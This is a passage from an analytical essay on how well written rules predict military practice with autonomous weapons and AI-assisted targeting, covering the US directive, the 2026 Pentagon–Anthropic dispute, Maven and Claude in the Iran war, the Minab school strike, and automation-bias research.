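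This is demanding, but four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, and that target only equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again targeting only equipment
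- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive doesn't define. The requirement for human judgment still applies after a waiver, but the review officials don't check that the weapon meets it.

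It is unclear whether any weapon has ever gone through the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that none had yet needed to. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a congressional research report from the same year that identified none, and notes that an official declined to discuss individual weapons in January 2023. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the Pentagon had waived it. In both cases, seven years of compliance had required the Pentagon to give up little, just as the submarine rule had required little of the US Navy before 1941. That compliance is poor evidence of what the Pentagon would do in a war against a strong enemy.

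### What has changed since 2012

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) exempted supervised defences only when they protected staffed installations and crewed platforms. The 2023 edition, the first major update in a decade, extended the exemption to the defence of drones and to networked defences in which the weapon is away from the base it protects. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, explained the new edition in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

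The new edition also dropped the 2012 requirement that designers ensure a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not pick new targets if its communications failed. A weapon meant to pick new targets after losing contact would still need senior approval, because it would count as autonomous. But the decision is now left to the reviewers, or to whoever grants the waiver, instead of being settled by a design rule.

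Most of the 2026 changes concern the people and contracts around the directive. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In June President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth combatant command, the Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

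None of these steps by itself changes who must approve an autonomous weapon. In July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update to the definitions, so the 2023 wording was presumably in force then. But a command devoted to autonomous warfare will want such weapons and will probably request approvals and waivers more often than existing commands do, so its creation is a better leading indicator than anything in the directive. The first publicly confirmed approval or waiver would be an even better indicator.

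### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, a binding internal rule on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all defence AI, from office software to weapons, and requires the main parts of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for it. On weapons, it builds on a 2022 policy that calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American wording.

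Britain has also said for years that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. How much that promise rules out depends on the definition. The 2017 edition of the British doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one that can understand higher-level intent. No machine could do that then, so Britain could buy almost anything without breaking its promise. Today's language models can arguably follow a commander's intent, so the old definition might now cover systems that its writers thought were decades away.

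China's position is even easier to comply with. In 2018 it told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that such a weapon has five characteristics: it is lethal, operates without human control from start to finish, can't be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. A second Chinese paper in 2022 used the same characteristics to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. Commanders already have reason to avoid a weapon that they can't switch off and that attacks their own side. The Israeli Harpy would be acceptable under this definition, and so, probably, would the V2U, since nothing suggests that it learns in flight. A forecast that China will not field an "unacceptable" weapon would almost certainly come true, but it would not help predict which weapons China will field.

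Russia rejects a new treaty and argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. In December 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined it in voting against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 countries supported. Russia's papers for the Geneva talks define such weapons as unmanned systems "other than ordnance", which seems to leave out drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target, such as the Lancet, the Molniya and the V2U.

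Russia's refusal to accept limits predicted the V2U better than its assurances that a person makes the final decision. But the vote itself is weak evidence. India voted against a similar resolution in 2023, and governments can oppose a treaty because they dislike the forum or distrust their rivals.

### Automatic air defences

Most of the older weapons that select their own targets shoot down missiles. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service on American warships in 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself when the crew switches it to automatic. The Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode. An anti-ship missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond, so they could lose the ship if a person had to approve each shot.

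Human supervisors do not always catch a weapon system's errors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that crews had operated Patriot in a largely automatic way and that the Army had trained them to trust the software. Patriot shot down the Tornado because it had classified the aircraft as a missile and the operators, with about a minute to decide, accepted the classification.

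The Patriot crews broke no rule on autonomy in 2003, because the directive did not appear until 2012, and even then it exempted supervised defences of this kind from senior review. Its general requirement for appropriate judgment now applies to such crews, but nobody has said whether a crew that relied on its screen for a minute would meet it.

The exemptions are more useful to a forecaster than the main rule because they show which weapons the Pentagon already had or expected to want. A reader of the 2012 list would have correctly expected the United States to keep using automatic defences. The 2023 addition suggests that it will also let weapons defend its drones automatically. That forecast would be useful to score by January 2028, the end of the usual five-year horizon.

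### Weapons that finish an attack alone

Under US definitions, most of the homing drones in Ukraine are semi-autonomous because the pilot picks the target before losing contact with the drone, so a US force could buy them without the senior review. In early 2025, Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomous weapons and no rule that applied to these drones.

The American category of semi-autonomous weapons can include missiles that most people would call autonomous. In 2014 the *New York Times* described a test in which an American anti-ship missile broke contact with its operators halfway to the target and then chose which of three ships to hit. The Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous. That is defensible, because the directive counts a particular flotilla as a specific target group, so an operator who picks the flotilla has in that sense picked the target.

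Probably nobody marked a target for the V2U drone before launch. If so, its use contradicts Russian statements that AI only prepares information for a person's decision. But those statements were not a published order, and the secret 2022 concept may well permit the drone.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim about an autonomous attack comes from a UN panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. In March 2021 it reported on fighting the year before, in which the UN-recognised government drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, attacked retreating troops and convoys. It said the systems could attack without a data link to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

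Newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had autonomously killed a person. The report doesn't support that, because the panel didn't identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had picked its own target, and wreckage can't show which mode a drone was flying in. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said in June 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM had a strong interest in saying so after the bad publicity, but it also had an interest in making the drone sound autonomous, since its marketing had earlier promoted the drone's machine learning. The best reading is that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and may have been able to attack without a data link to an operator, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

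The panel found that Turkey had violated the UN arms embargo by delivering the weapon, but the embargo did not concern autonomy. No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons, so even a proven autonomous attack would have been unlawful only if it had breached the ordinary law of war, for instance by failing to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

| Practice | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
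| Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode | US directive, from 2012 | Exempt from senior review |
| US missile that chose among three ships | US directive | Stretched, though defensible |
| Ukrainian homing drones | None in early 2025 | No rule to apply |
| V2U without a link | Russian statements that a person decides | Probably broken |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | UN arms embargo | Embargo broken, autonomy unproven |

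### Does practice lower the standard?

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that weapons that select targets have already changed what governments accept as human control. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts studied air-defence systems and the accidents involving them. Operators were formally in control, but they often couldn't understand how the system had classified an object, lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and had too little time to question the system, so they could do little except agree with it.

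According to this argument, practice also changes norms. Many armed forces have bought such systems and trained crews to use them without any public debate about how much control is enough, and over time the crews' minimal role comes to seem normal. When diplomats then discuss human control in Geneva, governments treat existing systems as acceptable and worry only about future ones, so the discussion starts from a standard that practice has already lowered.

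American officials reply that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, which is why a 2018 US paper for the same talks called "appropriate" a "flexible term". More control over each shot isn't always better, since an operator who must approve every interception may let a missile through. On this view, the directive's drafters knew about Phalanx and Patriot, thought them legitimate and wrote the rule to allow them, so the directive didn't weaken anything.

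The dates support the reply in one respect, because the Phalanx was three decades old when the Pentagon issued its directive, so practice had no earlier American text on autonomy to weaken. But Bode's claim is about unwritten expectations, which can shift without any text, and this makes it harder to disprove. The wider exemptions in 2023 fit the claim reasonably well, but they could also just reflect that the Pentagon now has many more drones to protect.

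The two sides agree that weapons come first and the rules accommodate them, though they disagree about whether this is a good thing. What the forces are testing now should therefore help predict the next edition of the directive.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract with an outside company differs from military rules because the armed forces can't change it alone. This was the issue between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy that allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

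The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from national security systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The formal supply chain risk designation followed within days.

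Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should set the limits, and that a supplier with its own limits might fail the forces during an operation. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás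 Maduro. Anthropic told the department that it had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's argument more generally, saying that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain.

The argument about uncertainty is stronger than the one about sabotage. Nobody disputed in the California case that Anthropic could neither shut down a deployed model nor see how the military used it, so the limits existed only as written terms. A commander might still reasonably avoid a tool whose terms forbid something he may need to do.

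Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't fit the definition of a supply chain risk in the procurement law Hegseth had cited. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. It held that the 2018 law's broader definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces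 its own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also intervene through a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026).

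The Pentagon will probably not have to accept the limits, however the litigation ends. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. The courts are deciding how far the department may punish a company that won't drop its conditions.

### What a refusal to be bound tells a forecaster

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, accepting limits on those two uses would have restricted it little in the short run. It gave up a lot by refusing them, since Claude was already in its classified systems and Hegseth credited it with "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon therefore presumably values keeping those uses open.

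Directive 3000.09 could not show how the Pentagon would react to a limit that it couldn't lift, because the Pentagon can revise the directive or waive the review it requires without outside approval. Hegseth's January memo was much more informative. It required "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, and seven weeks later he broke with a supplier that would not accept them. Like the Chinese Communist Party's 2013 list of reforms, the memo was a good forecast because its author controlled the outcome.

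But the refusal is only modest evidence that the Pentagon will use language models in autonomous weapons. A department with no such plans might also refuse, because it doesn't want suppliers judging its operations or because its leaders were angry, which is roughly what Lin found. If a forecaster had put the chance of such use within five years at 20%, and thought a refusal one and a half times as likely from a department that planned it as from one that didn't, the estimate would rise to about 27%. The 20% and the ratio are invented, but a much larger increase would require believing that only a department with such plans would have refused, and the evidence doesn't support that. The dispute is also nearly irrelevant to homing drones, which use small image-recognition programs.

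If the Pentagon had accepted the limits, that would have been better evidence of restraint than the directive is, because it would have needed someone else's agreement to drop them. Even so, the limits might not have held in a major war. The United States had also agreed on its submarine rule with other governments, and it abandoned the rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

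## Human approval of targets that AI recommends: written rules and practice

Anthropic's two limits would not have kept Claude out of the 2026 war with Iran. Claude helped recommend and rank targets, but people approved the strikes, so the company's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not apply. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who once led a geopolitics team at OpenAI, and Dorsey, who teaches international law, argue that the "red lines" AI companies advertise set a very low bar. They say this is because the lines concern weapons that act without people, while the companies' current products help people choose what to hit.

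### What the rules cover

Government rules have the same gap. The American directive concerns weapons that select and engage targets, so it doesn't cover a program that only adds a building to an officer's list. If the officer accepts the suggestion and a crew fires a missile at the building, a person has selected the target, and the missile doesn't count as autonomous. Software that suggests a thousand targets in a day therefore needs none of the approvals from three senior officials that are normally required for a drone that picks one truck by itself.

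Some texts cover AI that recommends targets, but they set few standards that an outsider could check. The law of war requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones, to take feasible precautions and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, however they found the target. Britain's JSP 936 applies to all defence AI. A non-binding declaration, launched by the United States in 2023 and joined by more than fifty countries, includes decision-support systems. It calls for governments to train their staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. None of these sets a minimum time for reviewing a target.

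Governments mostly promise that a person decides whether to strike. Pentagon officials stress that the Maven targeting platform does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Such a promise can easily prove correct as a forecast, because one person's approval is enough to fulfil it.

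### From database to strike

How much that approval is worth depends on what happens before it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the route of a planned American target, based on interviews with former military leaders. With what other reports add about the software, it runs roughly like this:

1. Analysts study satellite photos and other intelligence and record what a site is. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has built up over decades.
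2. Maven combines this information with newer data, suggests targets, ranks them and proposes weapons. A language model scans and summarises the relevant documents.
3. Military lawyers scrutinise the list. If they learn that a site is a school, it comes off.
4. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers check that the target is still legitimate. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel.
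5. A commander approves the strike.

Targets that move or weren't known beforehand can't go through this whole process, and Albergotti reports that the military designed its AI mainly for such targets.

The review can become a formality at several points without anyone breaking a rule. A lawyer judges the description in the file, so if the file wrongly calls a building a naval base, the advice can be legally correct but still useless. Reviewers late in the process request an image comparison only if they notice an anomaly, which is hard to do without seeing the older images. Air Force Times reports that Claude also drafts a legal justification for each strike, which saves time but means a reviewer starts from a finished argument for attacking. By the last step, the commander may assume that somebody earlier has checked the target properly.

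### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most detailed account of hurried approval is still Abraham's investigation of Lavender, the Israeli software that rates individuals. According to his sources, about two weeks into the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90% correct. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man. One described making dozens of these 20-second checks a day and adding nothing beyond a "stamp of approval".

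A 10% error rate on 37,000 names means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, but the true number could easily be different. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000, and the checkers may have defined Hamas membership loosely. Not everyone on the list was bombed. The sources said the mistakes included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared an operative's name or had ended up with an operative's old phone. A 20-second check that the target is male would catch almost none of these mistakes.

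The Israeli military, which denies using AI to identify militants, told the Guardian that its analysts must examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law and Israeli orders. This contradicts the officers, who said such checks were not compulsory. The military gave no figures for how long the checks took or how many names its analysts rejected, so its statement doesn't contradict what the officers said about the length of the checks.

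Readers can't tell which units the six unnamed officers served in or whether 20 seconds was typical after the first hectic weeks, and officers who talk to journalists about a war may be more troubled by it than their colleagues. But the six were describing their own conduct, which could expose them to prosecution, so they had little reason to make it sound worse. Some Israeli officers probably did approve people for killing this quickly, but it is unknown how many did so or for how long.

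### The first day in Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets struck at 13,000 after a month, while Shoker and Dorsey give more than 13,000 in 38 days. Their figure averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the 1,000 or more struck on the first day. They also note that the United States made more strikes in the first 100 hours than in the first six months of its campaign against Islamic State.

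Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior American officials said Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven vary more. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the software produced hundreds of coordinates and Claude ranked the targets. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a *New York Times* story carried by the Oman Observer, says that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

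For planned targets, the most plausible version is that the language model sorted sites that were already known. Central Command had built up its list over decades, so it didn't need a model to discover 1,000 sites overnight. It needed to sort them quickly, and language models are good at ranking and summarising. Whether a program finds sites or only ranks them matters less for human control than it seems, because the ranking still largely decides which sites people look at first.

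### The school in Minab

On that first day, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it.

Most accounts start with a human error made years earlier. The Decoder, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems weren't connected. In 2026 the military's databases still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti's sources therefore blamed human analysts and argued that AI, which can take in far more information, would have been unlikely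 to make the error. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

Later reporting made the software look more important. In July three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored the targeting platform's repeated built-in warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). In October Bloomberg cited people involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises its findings: Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and civilian-harm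 specialists had not assessed the site. Maven had also cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

On a reading that reconciles these accounts, people left a wrong entry in the database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, the platform warned that some of its data was old, and people approved the strike anyway. AI would then have contributed to the strike on the school without choosing the target. The hardest question is whether the strike would have happened without Maven. It might have, since the compound was probably on the list already. But a staff that needed hours for each list would have struck fewer sites on the first day, and might have looked longer at each one.

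Official inquiries have not established what part AI played in the strike. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness, but mentions no finding about AI. The Pentagon's own investigation would be the best evidence. The government had not released it four months after the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), and still had not by 23 October. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold it until after the November elections. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

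David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and nobody has reported otherwise. The human approval that governments promise was probably given, but it did not protect the children.

### How long proper review would take

Simple arithmetic shows what a thousand targets a day asks of reviewers:

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | People needed round the clock for one day |
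|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1, for less than a full shift |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 167 |

Keeping 21 reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 63 people on eight-hour shifts, or about 125 if two people check each target separately. That is a tiny part of a force with more than a million people in uniform. Reviewers need training and security clearances, which makes them scarcer than the raw number implies, but a rich military that gives each target 20 seconds has chosen to do so, because it could have hired more reviewers or struck fewer targets. The 24-hour limit also doesn't apply to planned targets, which staff can check weeks ahead when their own government is going to start the war.

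In Gaza, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or a little over three weeks for 100 officers working eight hours a day.

The United States has been cutting the staff who might check targets that AI recommends. A programme begun in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risks before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank that year from about 40 people to nine, according to Shoker and Dorsey. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, found that Central Command's team had gone from ten to one. If each target took half an hour to check, ten specialists on eight-hour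 shifts could check 160 a day, and one could check 16.

More review time alone would not have been enough in Minab. A reviewer who spent half an hour on a file that listed the school as a military site would probably still have approved the target, while one who had five minutes and searched the internet might not have. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that legal requirement concerns information at least as much as time.

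### Do people follow a machine's advice?

Experiments give some reason to doubt that human reviewers catch a fast machine's errors reliably enough to make it safe. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers in a simulation to decide whether people in images were enemy fighters or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

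Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a military setting. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course may therefore lead sceptical military personnel to trust AI too much.

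In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants in imaginary criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before making their own judgement. Targeting software is designed to show its recommendation first, so military reviewers work in the less favourable order.

None of the three experiments tested trained targeting staff, and the volunteers' mistakes could not kill anyone. Professionals might be more careful, or more hurried. The evidence from real operations is patchy but consistent with the experiments. Patriot crews accepted their system's wrong classification in 2003, and Bloomberg's sources describe the same habit of accepting a system's output at Central Command.

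Deferring to software is sometimes right. If a program is right 90% of the time and a tired officer only 70%, the officer who overrules it will usually make things worse. Holbrook's robot gave random advice, so following it could only do harm, and the experiment is a poor guide to how much damage deference does when the software is good. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's approach, but settling it requires measuring both the software and the people using it. Shoker and Dorsey want the two tested together at wartime speed, and complain that companies mostly test their models alone. The Pentagon has reported one relevant exercise, in which an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. A faster check is better only if it catches as many errors, which that figure doesn't measure.

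### Is the gap systematic?

A stronger claim is that official statements are always a poor guide to human control over recommended targets, because they describe who approves a target, while practice depends on how long that person has to decide, what they can see and how often they refuse. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough. The stronger claim fits both Gaza and Minab.

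However, two cases don't show how the whole system works, particularly two that became famous because something went wrong. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and outsiders don't know how many of them were carefully reviewed. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count by Airwars, a monitoring group, of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, but some of those people died in strikes that had been properly reviewed, since the law allows some civilian harm. The gap between the written rules and practice may also be smaller than critics say. The governments promised that a person would make the decision, not that the person would spend half an hour on it, and they seem to have kept that promise.

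The rejection rate would help most to settle how many of the software's errors reviewers catch. Suppose software is wrong in 10% of its recommendations and reviewers reject 1%. Even if every rejection is justified, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. In general, the share they catch can't be higher than the rejection rate divided by the error rate. A high rejection rate proves less, because reviewers who rejected 10% at random would also catch only a tenth of the errors, so someone would have to audit a sample of approved targets as well. No force publishes any of these numbers, even though officials and companies now share more about Maven than ever, including video demonstrations, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports.

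The claim that practice falls short everywhere is therefore plausible but unproven. The individual promises can still be scored:

| Claim | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| US: commanders, not software, decide on strikes | No report of a strike without human approval | Probable hit |
| Israel: analysts examine targets independently | Denied by officers who describe 20-second checks | Contested |
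| US 2022 programme: closer checks for civilians before attacks | Ended in 2025, and specialists did not assess the Minab site | False alarm |
| 2023 declaration: staff trained to resist automation bias | Some staff reportedly trusted Maven too much | Unresolved, doing poorly |

The third row matters most to a forecaster. Of the American texts here, only the 2022 programme included a commitment on the quality of review, and the Pentagon could drop it at any time. The staff cuts in 2025 would have been a better guide to how the Pentagon would check targets in a war than the programme was when it came out.

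Since the Minab strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven software, The Yeshiva World reports. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, though it can't correct the official databases. Staff must also refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. These changes might well have saved the school. But they also leave more of the checking to the system that recommends the targets, so the person who approves a target will increasingly be approving the system's check of its own work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told Albergotti that over-reliance on machines risked "short-circuiting critical human review", and the new procedures make that risk harder to see from outside.

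## What procurement, budgets and exercises add to the texts

A forecaster can use other evidence alongside a text, such as the staff cuts at Central Command, budgets, requests for bids from companies, new headquarters, exercises, and the wreckage of weapons collected by the enemy. A forecaster who sees all of this may not need the texts.

The table compares the main kinds of evidence. The lead times are rough, because each rests on a handful of cases.

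| Evidence | What it reveals | Usual lead before use | How it misleads | How easy to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine, strategies, officers' writings | Intended uses and the reasons for them | From years before to years after | Wishes look like plans | Easy; Russia hid its 2022 concept |
| Budgets | Priorities and rough scale | One to three years | A request may never become money | Hard for totals, easy for secret programmes |
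| Procurement notices | The exact task a unit wants done | Months to two years | Many prototypes lead nowhere | Easy afterwards; CSET's Chinese documents are no longer online |
| Supplier contracts | Whose product, and on what terms | One to four years | A signed contract doesn't show use | Fairly easy, unless a dispute reaches court |
| New commands and career fields | Who will operate the systems | Often after first use, before wide use | Old units get new names | Very hard |
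| Exercises | What units can already operate | Months to a few years | Organisers fix the result | Hard for vehicles, easy for software |
| Approvals and waivers for autonomous weapons | That a particular weapon is close to service | Probably weeks to months | Exempt weapons never need one | Very easy |
| Wreckage | What a weapon contained | None | Parts don't show which mode was on | Impossible once the enemy has it |

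The earliest evidence is mostly the weakest. Wreckage proved that Russia's later V2U drones had no radio link, but only after Russia had used them. A waiver of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons would be nearly as strong evidence and would come a little earlier, but the Pentagon has never published one. *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, notes that the House's 2027 defence bill would order updates to that policy, so the rules may also change before outsiders see them applied.

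### Requests, votes and contracts

Budget figures depend on which stage of the budget one reads. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator, previously had about $226 million. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon requested about $54 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts, some 240 times as much. The House Appropriations Committee offered $1 billion, which is more than four times the old figure but less than 2% of the request.

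The gap is so wide partly because the Pentagon had put almost all of the $54 billion into a reconciliation bill, a special budget law that the Senate can pass by simple majority. This money is less certain than annual funding and takes longer to have an effect. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Pentagon for having committed only half of the money in the previous reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. When Congress falls back on temporary funding, as it did for the whole of fiscal 2025, that funding doesn't extend programmes paid for through reconciliation. The appropriators dislike reconciliation and have an interest in defending their own annual bills, but the 50% figure is easy to check, and it suggests that a budget vote is a poor guide to delivery dates.

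Chinese procurement notices are much more specific than any Chinese strategy paper. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, gives the example of a Chinese unit that in August 2025 wanted a system built on a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles.

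Notices can also contradict public statements by powerful people. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which American export rules restrict. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. But many other notices require Chinese technology, and they say they can't tell how many American chips the PLA uses.

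The PLA could stop publishing procurement notices, but then commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry wouldn't know what to bid for. CSET thinks the notices are so explicit because the PLA wants those firms' bids. Deleting the notices later would do the PLA much less harm, so an analyst who relies on them should save copies.

New commands are similarly hard to hide, because they need recruits, who must know that the jobs exist. The US Army created its own autonomy command on 2 October (Demarest (2026), *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*), and each of the other services is to set up a headquarters under the planned national command (Myers and Tucker (2026), *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is also introducing new career fields for people who will operate robots. These are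 a more serious commitment than a speech, since the armed forces have to train, promote and pay the people in them for twenty years.

### Do texts matter once the money is visible?

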